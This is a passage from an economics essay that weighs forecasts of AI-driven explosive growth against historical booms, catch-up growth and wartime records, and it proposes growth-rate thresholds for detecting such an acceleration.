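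### Adding three points or multiplying by ten

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, objects to Davidson's tenfold steps. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, nowhere near 30. The size of the multiple also depends on how slow early growth was. The rise to 3% was tenfold if early growth was 0.3%, but a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, in which case the same logic would allow future growth of 300%.

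Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive but defends it by imagining an economist in 1600 who refuses to rule out 3% growth because growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. A colleague mistakenly dismisses the possibility, objecting that history shows a rise of only 0.3 points and that 3% growth would absurdly compress centuries of progress into decades.

But Davidson chose a date that he knew preceded an acceleration. An economist who applied the tenfold rule in 1910, soon after world growth first passed 3%, would have predicted a rise to 30% that still hasn't happened. Davidson also suggests counting an early growth rate only if societies sustained it for several doublings of output. At 0.03% a year, one doubling takes about 2,300 years, so this excludes only the very lowest rates. It doesn't settle whether the rise from 0.03% to 3% was one step or two. Ratios are a good answer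 to someone who calls 30% growth absurd, but they give little reason to expect it. To find such a reason, a forecaster has to ask what stopped earlier booms and whether AI would remove the obstacle.

### Which limits AI would lift

Catch-up growth ends when a country has little left to copy. This limit would not apply to a frontier economy that grows by building machines to do its work, but such an economy would still have to find something worth producing. Jones points out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times as rich (closer to 700), while all of history has raised American incomes to only about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation. Davidson replies that some people already consume $1 million a year, against average world output of about $10,000 per person. Raising everyone to that level would take 18 years at 30% growth, without any new kinds of goods.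 The true room for this kind of growth is smaller, because some of what the rich buy is scarce by nature, such as a house in the centre of Paris. That room would also shrink as incomes rose, as the gap between Japan and America did after 1950.

**The labour force.** Singapore could double the share of its people at work only once, and the United States ran short of new workers by late 1943. AI that replaces labour would remove this limit, and most forecasts of explosive growth depend on it. Capital has diminishing returns because investment adds machines but no people. If machines could also do the people's work, including building more machines, returns would stop diminishing. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, which would be enough to double the machines again. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find this result in nearly every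 standard model they review.

If machines also do research, they improve as they multiply, and growth can keep speeding up. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this happens even though ideas are getting harder to find, provided that doubling the machines raises output by at least about 60%. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) disputes their estimate of how much research adds to productivity. The estimate is based on past research by humans, and the think tank expects the effect to fall towards zero as research effort multiplies.

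**Saving.** With full automation, saving would matter more than before. Suppose that machines do all the work and each dollar's worth of them produces *q* dollars of output a year. If society invests a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, growth is

*g* = *s* × *q* − *d*

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which machines become able to do every task within either 5 or 20 years. In both cases growth settles at 18% a year. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) traces this figure to the simulation's assumptions that *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 10%. Households respond to high returns by investing 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10.

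That is more than any East Asian economy invested during its boom. The table applies the formula to lower investment shares and more productive machines, with wear held at 10%.

| Share of output invested | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5% | 15% | 27.5% |
| 40% (about South Korea's peak) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 47% (Singapore's peak) | 13.5% | 37% | 60.5% |
| 56% | 18% | 46% | 74% |

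Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions about machines, even a fully automated economy with an investment share of 25% would grow no faster than the world does today. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth from an investment share of only 20%, because they estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. Their assumptions imply a *q* of about 1.5 and almost no wear. If equipment lost 30% of its value a year, the economy would have to invest 40% to grow as fast, which they note East Asian countries have done. They leave out the cost of robots and use a middle estimate of the computing power of a human brain. With an estimate ten times as high, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. The most important number in these models is *q*, and Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of it for an economy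 of robots, power stations, mines and data centres.

**Time to build.** AI might shorten the wait for a factory or a power station, but would not remove it. The wait slows compounding because machines on order can't yet build other machines. If every machine took *n* years to come into use, the formula would become *g* = *s* × *q* × e<sup>−*gn*</sup> − *d*. In Korinek and Suh's case, a one-year wait would cut growth from 18% to 14%, a two-year wait to 12% and a five-year wait to 8%. Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect of such delays minor, but a two-year wait would cut their 30% growth to about 20%.

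**Demand.** Hong Kong and Taiwan sold their extra output to the rest of the world, and the American government bought the bombers, but the world has no outside customer. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if AI took over people's jobs and wages collapsed, too few consumers would be left to buy what the machines made. Korinek and Suh's simulations show wages collapsing before automation is complete. But every dollar of output is also a dollar of someone's income. If the income goes to the owners of machines and they spend it on more machines, GDP still grows, because new machines count as final goods. Weak demand would limit growth if the owners hoarded their income or stopped investing because they saw no eventual buyers. That could cause a slump, but it doesn't set a maximum growth rate.

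**Land and materials.** Natural resources did little to restrain the booms in Japan and Singapore because a single country can import what it lacks. The world as a whole cannot do this, so they could restrain global growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of world income below 5%. In their model, if AI replaces labour and land is the only fixed input, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by land's share. If that share stayed at 5%, TFP growth of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when labour is the scarce input. Growth would be slower if scarce resources became more important as machines multiplied.

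### The tasks left to people

Growth is fastest in these models when machines can do every task. If some necessary tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back the rest, as a slow worker holds back an assembly line. Economists call such tasks weak links.

Clancy explains the idea with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential, and that machines can now do half of them instantly. If the displaced researchers can't switch to the remaining tasks, invention doesn't speed up. If they can, twice as many people work on each remaining task, and invention goes twice as fast. Now suppose that machines take over 1% of tasks each year, while each task needs 1% more work each year because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays constant even as automation continues.

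Erdil and Besiroglu use the same idea to argue for explosive growth. Let *f* be the share of tasks that machines can't do, and suppose machines do unlimited amounts of everything else. If people move freely to the remaining tasks, and tasks substitute poorly for each other (an elasticity of 0.5, near the low end of estimates for capital and labour), output rises by a factor of 1/*f*<sup>2</sup>. Annual growth then depends on how quickly automation happens. The rates below are in addition to ordinary growth.

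| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Growth per year, spread over 10 years | Growth per year, spread over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4 | 15% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 16 | 32% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 58% | 10% |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will automate tasks, and less about weak links. Growth would be explosive if AI automated three quarters of tasks in a decade, but if that took half a century, growth would resemble a slower version of the East Asian booms. Besiroglu expects fast automation because AI could take over many tasks at once with few changes to the workplace, and because companies can buy more computing power whenever it is profitable. Clancy replies that the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade without visibly speeding up economic growth. He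 expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as crops that need a season to grow, drugs that need trials, licensing rules, and audiences who want human performers. Besiroglu thinks engineers could shorten many of these delays, for example by testing dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year.

Benjamin Jones adds that a sector's share of the economy shrinks as it becomes more productive. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but corn is now so cheap that farming has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent. He also doubts that automating a task always lets us do more of it. Self-driving cars replace drivers, for example, but adding more of them doesn't get passengers home faster.

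Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Around half of past American growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. The steady 2% growth at the frontier therefore already includes the effect of a century of automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

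In one of their simulations, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In the fastest, where every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Weak links could also make a late acceleration sharper because, as Besiroglu notes, once machines take over the last tasks, all the productivity that those tasks were holding back comes into use.

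### Forecasts against the records

Epoch AI's GATE model combines the cost of training AI with a standard growth model. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, world growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year somewhere between 50% and 70% automation. They then added three frictions: displaced workers never change tasks, investors doubt how far automation can go, and AI developers capture only part of the value they create. With these frictions, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

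That matches Singapore's best eight years, but for the whole world, which has no richer economies to sell to or learn from. The model's default version fits the present badly. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the largest commitment at the time, and world growth in 2027 at 23%, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain the investment gap. The model also leaves out the slow spread of technology and the difficulty of building robots, which would lower its growth figures, and TFP growth, which would raise them.

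People who forecast growth directly expect much slower growth than the models predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in 2045–49 if the scenario happened, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%.

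| Source | Condition | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists | All things considered, US, 2045–49 | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Rapid AI progress, US, 2045–49 | 3.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Rapid AI progress, US, 2045–49 | 5.3% |
| Latham-Proença | Half of the remaining human tasks automated | 7.7% |
| Potlogea and Ho | 40% of tasks automated, with frictions | 12% |
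| Latham-Proença | Three quarters of the remaining human tasks automated | 12.1% |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks automated | 18% |
| Potlogea and Ho | 30% of tasks automated, default settings | above 20% |

The economists' rapid-scenario forecast is about a fifth of Korinek and Suh's figure, although businesses in that scenario have two decades to adopt AI that can do most work. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. The economists were also unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for the rapid scenario.

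Many economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave reasons that resemble the limits above, such as slow adoption and the years it takes to build power plants. A number also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. The wartime United States and Taiwan in 2026 show that a rich economy can grow that fast for a short time, so the lack of precedent concerns only how long such growth can last. The record is also weak evidence of a ceiling for an economy that could add workers by building them, because no developed economy has ever been able to do that.

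*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates as low as 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu assumed in 2024 that businesses would profitably automate 4.6% of all tasks within ten years and save 27% of the labour cost of each. His estimate and Korinek and Suh's 18% describe different technologies, so both could be right.

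### If poor countries adopt AI later

In East Asia's booms, countries that were catching up grew faster than the leading economies, but AI may reverse this. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, published in August 2026 by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), models such a reversal. Latham-Proença assumes that rich countries and China automate all their work over 15 years, which raises their growth from 2% to 18%. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

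A constant delay creates a growing gap when the leader is accelerating. The essay compares this to cyclists on a descent, where a rider thirty seconds behind falls further back in metres as the leader speeds up. In the model, AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth. A poor country that adopts it ten years late misses ten years of that extra growth, so its income ends up lower by a factor of e<sup>0.16 × 10</sup>, or about five, than if it had adopted AI at once. Nothing in the model closes this gap later.

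Latham-Proença gives several reasons for the delay. Much of a rich country's output comes from office work, which AI can automate first. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity, and save less by replacing workers, because wages are lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000.

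To estimate the delay, he starts from a study of 25 technologies by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, which implies that the internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow adopters 6 to 8 years after fast ones. He adds a few years because poor countries use new technologies less intensively even after they arrive. As a check, he supposes that machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country and that their cost halves every three years. Automation then becomes profitable there after about ten years (3 × log<sub>2</sub>(10)).

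In year 15 of the model, rich countries grow by 18% and poorer ones by about 5%. World growth would still be about 17% at market exchange rates, because rich countries would by then produce about nine tenths of the world's output. Poorer countries would speed up later, and their growth could then look like an ordinary catch-up boom even though AI caused it.

The fixed delay is probably too simple, and it may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, noted that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, including electricity. Poor countries that succeeded often began by using low wages to win export orders, and AI could close that route by automating the same jobs. But AI could also help a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find engineers, and demand for minerals could raise poor countries' exports. Lucas's formula also predicts that followers grow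 faster the further they fall behind, but it fits only economies that could absorb foreign technology, and Latham-Proença's reasons for delay explain why many might not absorb it.

### How much past durations can tell

The typical boom of about ten years is a better guide to partial automation than to full automation. Automating a fixed share of tasks gives a one-off gain, like moving workers off farms. If automating 75% of tasks raised output 16-fold, growth of 30% a year would deliver the whole gain in under 11 years. At the same rate, a fourfold gain from automating half of tasks would take about five years.

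Past booms are much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything and build their own replacements. Regression to the mean describes countries that fell back towards a world average. No country in the postwar data changed the frontier, so the pattern can't show what happens if AI raises the average. Growth at the frontier has clearly accelerated only once, during the nineteenth century, and the faster growth has lasted ever since.

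Some past slowdowns had causes other than a shortage of workers or ideas. Coups, wars and debt crises ended many booms, and AI would not prevent them. Jones thinks very fast growth would itself create political resistance, because people whose equipment and skills became worthless within a few years would ask governments for protection. Erdil and Besiroglu point to Britain's attempt to keep its new industrial machinery from spreading. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

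## How far above the records a threshold must sit

Catch-up growth could affect more people than any other cause that might push growth past a threshold without AI, since 86% of people live in countries that the IMF classes as emerging or developing. Any threshold for world growth must therefore be at least as high as the fastest growth that catch-up could produce worldwide.

### The fastest the world could grow by catching up

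World growth is the average of growth in rich and poorer countries, weighted by their shares of output. If rich countries produce a share *s* of world output, then

world growth = *s* × (growth in rich countries) + (1 − *s*) × (growth in poorer countries)

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts the advanced economies' share of world output in 2025 at 39.4% with PPP weights. Their share is larger at market exchange rates. The appendix's growth tables show that advanced economies grew by 1.9% in 2025, the others by 4.4%, and the world by 2.9% at market exchange rates. A share of about 60% fits these figures, since 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 2.9, though rounding could move it by a few points either way.

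Now suppose that every poorer country grew by 10% a year, roughly China's official average over its 33-year boom, while the rich ones grew by 2%. With PPP weights, the world would grow by 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8% in the first year. Growth would then speed up slightly, because the fast-growing countries would make up more and more of the world economy. Over ten years the average would be

(0.4 × 1.02<sup>10</sup> + 0.6 × 1.10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> − 1 = 7.4%

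The table repeats the calculation with market exchange rates and with two other growth rates for poorer countries. The lower rate is the average for emerging and developing Asia from 2008 to 2017, and the higher is about what Singapore achieved in its best eight years.

| Growth in every poorer country | PPP weights: first year | PPP weights: ten-year average | Market rates: first year | Market rates: ten-year average |
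|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| 13% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 6.4% | 7.6% |

The 10% row is already far beyond anything likely to happen. It requires 154 economies, including several at war, to match China's record at the same time. Their growth as a group averaged 5.0% a year from 2008 to 2017, and its recent peak was 7.0%, in 2021. The IMF expects 3.7% in 2026 and 4.4% in 2027, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). The East Asian booms also relied on selling to richer countries, and 86% of the world's people could not all do that at once.

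Catch-up on this scale would also end. Emerging and developing economies have 86.1% of the world's people and 60.1% of its output at PPP, so their average income is about a quarter of the rich countries'. If they grew at China's pace of 10% a year, or about 9% per person, they would catch up in about twenty years. Even in this impossible case, world growth at PPP weights would peak at 8.9% in the twentieth year, short of 10%, and then fall back towards 2%.

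For world growth to reach 10% in a year while rich countries grew by 2%, every poorer country would have to grow by 15% with PPP weights, or by 22% at market exchange rates. For world growth to reach 30%, poorer countries would have to grow by 49% with PPP weights, or by 72% at market exchange rates.

Faster growth in rich countries would raise the ceiling on world growth. If they grew by 5% a year, as Western Europe and Japan did while catching up, and poorer countries grew by 10%, the world would grow by 8% with PPP weights and 7% at market rates. A world threshold of 10% is above all of these cases, though by only a third of a percentage point in the most extreme one.

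### The fastest the world has grown

Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* reproduces the World Bank's estimates of world output since 1962, at 2015 prices and market exchange rates. Only three years had growth above 6%:

| Period | World growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 6.6% |
| 1973 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 6.4% |
| Best three years, 1964–66 | 5.9% |
| Best ten years, 1963–73 | 5.3% |

The average since 1961 is about 3.5%, according to Trading Economics. Between 1973 and 2021, growth exceeded 5% only once, in 1976.

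The best decade, 1963–73, is surprisingly close to the 5.9% that the catch-up calculation gives at market exchange rates, even though most poor countries grew much more slowly than 10% at the time. Many of the countries now counted as rich were still catching up. Japan's income per person was growing by 9% a year in the 1960s, and Western Europe had not yet finished recovering and modernizing. Rich countries can't repeat this, since most are now close to the frontier. Another such decade would have to come from growth in China, India and the rest of the developing world.

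The fast growth in 2021 was a rebound. Using PPP weights, the IMF estimates that world output fell by 2.7% in 2020 and grew by 6.7% in 2021, slightly faster than the 1964 record in the World Bank's series. Over the two years, output rose by only 3.8%.

The rebound could easily have been bigger. World growth had averaged 3.3% in 2018 and 2019. If output had returned in 2021 to the level it would have reached without the pandemic, it would have grown by

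1.033<sup>2</sup> / 0.973 − 1 = 9.7%

A year slightly worse than 2020, followed by a complete recovery, would therefore push world growth above 10% for one year without any contribution from AI. For growth to reach 15%, world output would have to fall by about 7%, more than twice the largest fall since 1961, and recover completely the following year.

War has not produced faster world growth either. The combined output of the eight great powers in Harrison's wartime accounts grew by 7.0% in its best year, 1943, when American output grew by 17%.

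### Five thresholds, three territories, three durations

The table below compares five thresholds with the records. "Large frontier economy" means a rich economy that produces at least 2% of world output, which today includes the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. "Reached" means growth has already met the threshold without AI doing people's work. "Reachable" means no economy in that territory has met it, but a known cause could plausibly produce it. "None" means neither is true. Three-year and ten-year rates are compound averages.

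| Territory | Length | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any country | 1 year | Reached: India 2025, 7.6% | Reached: Ireland 2021, 16.3% | Reached: Ireland 2021, 16.3% | Reached: Macao 2023, 75% | Reached: Equatorial Guinea 1997, 150% |
| Any country | 3 years | Reached: India 2023–25, 7.3% | Reached: Ireland 2020–22, 10.3% | Reached: Azerbaijan 2005–07, 29% | Reached: Azerbaijan 2005–07, 29% | Reached: Guyana 2022–24, 46% |
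| Any country | 10 years | Reached: China 2008–17, 8.3% | Reached: Ethiopia 2008–17, 10.1% | Reached: Guyana 2016–25, above 20% | Reached: Guyana 2016–25, above 20% | Reached: Equatorial Guinea 1996–2005, above 30% |
| Large frontier economy | 1 year | Reached: US 2021, 6.2% | Reached: US 1941, 17.7% | Reached: US 1942, 18.9% | Reachable: postwar rebound (France 1946, 52%) | Reachable: postwar rebound (France 1946, 52%) |
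| Large frontier economy | 3 years | Reached: US 1941–43, 17.9% | Reached: US 1941–43, 17.9% | Reached: US 1941–43, 17.9% | Reachable: postwar rebound (West Germany 1946–50, 20%) | None |
| Large frontier economy | 10 years | Reached: US 1933–43, 10.3% | Reached: US 1933–43, 10.3% | None | None | None |
| World | 1 year | Reached: 1964, 6.6% | Reachable: full rebound from a fall like 2020's | None | None | None |
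| World | 3 years | Reached: 1964–66, 5.9% | None | None | None | None |
| World | 10 years | Reached: 1963–73, 5.3% | None | None | None | None |

A threshold in the table fails if any country can meet it. Guyana's economy grew 7.1-fold between 2017 and 2025, already more than the 6.2-fold that ten years at 20% require. Equatorial Guinea's economy grew 4.2-fold in 1996 and 1997. It then needed only 16% a year for eight years to average 30% over the decade, and by the World Bank's figures it grew faster than that. The ten-year cells may look surprising because earlier booms of that length fell well short of 20% a year.

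France and West Germany were large economies after the war but were well behind the United States in productivity, so the table marks their rebounds as reachable instead of reached. A rich country could collapse and recover without being behind the frontier. West Germany's output had fallen far enough to allow three years of 30% growth, but neither it nor any other large economy grew that fast.

The ten-year American record starts at the bottom of the Depression, so 10% is a generous estimate of how fast a frontier economy can grow over a decade.

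A national threshold also gives many false positives in ordinary years. These are the numbers of economies in the IMF's tables that grew by at least 10%, 20% and 30%, leaving out eight African countries, from Sierra Leone to Zimbabwe:

| Year | At least 10% | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
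| 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every year from 2020 to 2024, at least one country grew by more than 30%, and none did so because of AI. Guyana accounts for four of the six cases. The others are the Maldives, where tourists returned in 2021, and Macao, whose casinos reopened to visitors from mainland China. The IMF classifies Macao as an advanced economy, so restricting the threshold to rich countries would not have excluded it. Its economy grew by 75% in 2023 but was still about 10% smaller in 2025 than in 2019.

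### What extra conditions remove

A forecaster using national figures has to add conditions. The 31 economies that grew by at least 10% in 2021 illustrate the effect of each condition.

The rule that output must exceed its previous peak by the threshold is the most effective. Of the 31, only Ireland, Guyana and Türkiye pass it. Croatia, for example, fails because its 12.6% growth in 2021 took output only 3% above its 2019 level. The rule is also easy to apply, because it needs only the GDP series.

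The rule excludes little of the growth from a resource boom. In a copy of the World Bank's growth series posted by the GitHub user bumbeishvili, Azerbaijan's output passed its 1990 level in 2005 and then grew by another 34.5% in 2006. That would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth if the definition applied to single countries. In the same series, Bosnia grew by 21%, 89% and 34% in 1995–97, an average of 45% a year. The rule probably excludes most of Bosnia's growth, since the war had destroyed so much of the economy.

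A minimum economy size excludes Guyana, Ireland, Azerbaijan and Macao. No economy with at least 2% of world output grew by 10% or more in any year from 2018 to 2025, and India came closest, with 9.7% in 2021. The drawback is that AI could transform a small, well-run country such as Singapore before a large one, and a size rule would miss this. The rule also does not exclude China, which was already one of the world's largest economies when it grew by more than 11% a year from 2005 to 2010.

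Excluding export booms is harder, because it requires a judgement about what caused the growth. One method is to leave out an economy if a single industry or net exports supply most of its growth. Irish officials already publish a measure of domestic demand that does roughly this. Taiwan is harder to classify. Net exports supplied only about a third of its growth in the third quarter of 2026, but investment by exporters supplied much of the rest, so probably only a strict rule would exclude it.

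Such a rule could also exclude real cases. If AI systems in American data centres did office work for customers worldwide, the United States would record a huge export boom, which is exactly what the threshold is meant to detect. It is therefore better to apply an export rule only to physical goods and to profits that companies move between countries. World output does not need the rule, because one country's exports are another's imports and cancel out in the total.

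Another condition is that rich countries must grow faster than poorer ones. In catch-up growth, poorer countries grow faster, as they did in the IMF's data in every year from 2018 to 2025, including the pandemic years. In Latham-Proença's model of delayed adoption, rich countries grow faster. World growth of 7% could be an extraordinary decade of catch-up if poorer countries were growing faster, but not if rich countries were, because they have nobody to catch up with.

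Wartime mobilization passes the frontier condition, since in 1942 the United States was growing faster than almost anyone. But mobilization is easy to identify from the large rise in military spending and the fall in unemployment from 10% or more to 1%. The condition would also miss AI-driven growth if poorer countries adopted AI quickly while rich ones restricted it. Faster growth at the frontier may also speed up growth in poorer countries through ordinary copying, so both groups could accelerate within a few years of each other, which makes the gap between them most useful early on.

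### The case for 30%

A threshold of 30% for world growth is more than four times the best year on record and about four times the highest ten-year average that catch-up at 10% could produce. That margin is large enough that most disputes about measurement don't matter. Re-estimates of Chinese growth differ from the official figures by at most about 2.5 points a year, and the choice between PPP and market exchange rates currently changes measured world growth by about half a point. Even if later starters broke East Asia's records, as Lucas's formula implies they could, world growth would still be far below 30%.

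The threshold also suits the aim of detecting a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, since a smaller acceleration might not amount to one. Davidson lists the gap between 30% growth and anything observed among the main objections to expecting such growth, but the same gap is an advantage when choosing a threshold.

A threshold this high has two weaknesses. AI could change the economy enormously without pushing growth past it, and if growth did pass it, the signal would come late.

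In several of the models already discussed, including Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, growth reaches only 12 to 18% a year even when AI does much or all of the work. At those rates the economy would double every four to six years, which no large country has done for long, but a forecaster using a 30% threshold would miss the acceleration.

People who take fast growth seriously also disagree about whether growth will ever reach such a level. Davidson reports that Cotra's draft put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. He describes transformative AI as AI that drives world growth of 20 to 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen by the end of the century.

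To illustrate the delay, suppose that world growth starts at 3% and doubles every five years. It passes 10% in the ninth year, 20% in the fourteenth and 30% in the seventeenth. The world economy is about 1.6 times its original size when growth reaches 10%, and about six times when growth reaches 30%. Anyone who needed the signal in order to prepare would have about eight years less warning with a 30% threshold than with a 10% one.

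A duration requirement adds to the delay. Read strictly, Besiroglu's definition requires ten years of 30% growth, so the economy would be almost 14 times as large before anyone could say the definition had been met.

### The case for a lower bar

The table contains no case of world growth of 10% a year over three years, and the catch-up calculation explains why one is unlikely. If every poorer country grew by 10% a year, world growth would average about 7% over three years with PPP weights. A rebound could produce a single year of 10% growth, but a rebound at that rate for three years in a row would require output to have fallen by about 14% first, roughly five times the fall in 2020. At 10%, requiring the rate to hold over three years rules out most of the cases that would otherwise call for a higher threshold.

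Economic theory also gives some support to a lower threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu favour a model in which growth depends on how many people there are to have ideas. In that model, the highest long-run growth rate should be close to the highest population growth rate, about 3% a year, which fits the record at the frontier. If the model is right, an economy whose workers and inventors are all people could not keep growing by 10% a year once it had run out of things to copy. Sustained 10% growth at the frontier would then be nearly as strong a sign of a new kind of worker as 30% growth.

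In the survey that Davidson relied on, economists' mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth of 10% is about seven standard deviations above that mean. But the survey is a poor guide to extremes. It did not cover outcomes with less than a 10% chance, the experts received data only from 1900 onwards, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

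The lower threshold has a smaller margin for error. If poorer countries somehow matched Singapore's 13%, world growth would average 9.7% over ten years with PPP weights, and an error of half a percentage point could put it above the threshold. At market exchange rates, the average would be only 7.6%.

Another reason to prefer market exchange rates here is that they give rich countries a weight of about 60%, which makes catch-up look smaller and an acceleration at the frontier look larger. The table compares catch-up at 10% a year with a case in which every rich country grows by 20% and poorer ones continue at their present 4.4%.

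| | PPP weights | Market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up alone: poorer countries 10%, rich countries 2% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Frontier acceleration: rich countries 20%, poorer countries 4.4% | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Difference | 3.8 points | 8.6 points |

A 10% threshold lies comfortably between the two cases with market weights, but barely below the second with PPP weights. PPP weights are better for comparing living standards, but the purpose here is to detect a change that begins in rich countries.

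#### When only one country accelerates

If AI speeds up growth in one country first, world growth will be slow to reflect it. The United States produces 14.6% of world output at PPP. If it grew by 20% a year while the rest of the world kept growing at its 2025 rate, world growth would be about 6% in the first year, less than in 2021. World growth would not pass 10% until the tenth year, when the US economy would have grown more than fivefold. If the United States grew by 30% a year, world growth would pass 10% in the fourth year.

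A threshold for large frontier economies would detect AI-driven growth much sooner than a world threshold, but it must be higher, because the United States averaged 17.9% growth for three years during World War II. A threshold of 20% for three years, counting only growth above the previous peak, excludes both the war and the postwar rebounds. But it is only about two points above the American record, and estimates of that growth have changed by more than two points between editions of the national accounts. A ten-year threshold could be set at 15%, well above the 10.3% the United States averaged in 1933–43, but it would take a decade to confirm.

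The other way to lower the threshold is to apply it to the rich countries as a group. A local cause is less likely to change the whole group's growth than one country's. Ireland's accounts and Taiwan's chips, for example, hardly affect the total because both economies are a small part of it. In the IMF's tables, the group's best recent year was 2021, when it grew by 6.1% after shrinking by 3.9%. Three years of 10% growth for the whole group would far exceed the combined record of the great powers at war.

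If rich countries as a group grew by 10% while poorer ones continued at 4.4%, the world would grow by 6.6% with PPP weights and 7.8% at market exchange rates. Both figures are below 10%, so a 10% threshold for rich countries can detect an acceleration that a 10% world threshold would miss. The rich-country threshold would miss an acceleration that began in China or India, and anyone using it would still need to check that war spending was not the cause.

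#### Fixed rates and multiples

A threshold defined as a tenfold increase in growth depends on the baseline, which varies between economies and over time. The IMF projects 2031 growth of 1.5% in advanced economies and 3.1% worldwide, so a tenfold increase would mean 15% or 31%. Davidson thinks growth may well stagnate over the century, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. If growth at the frontier fell to 1%, a tenfold increase would bring it only to 10%, which the United States has already managed for ten years without AI.

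A fixed rate avoids this, and it would become more informative as growth slows. As poorer countries close the gap with richer ones, catch-up will add less to world growth, so the highest rate that causes predating AI could produce will fall. A 10% threshold for world growth would then exceed that rate by more in 2050 than it does now, unless many poor countries stay poor until then and all start growing rapidly at once.
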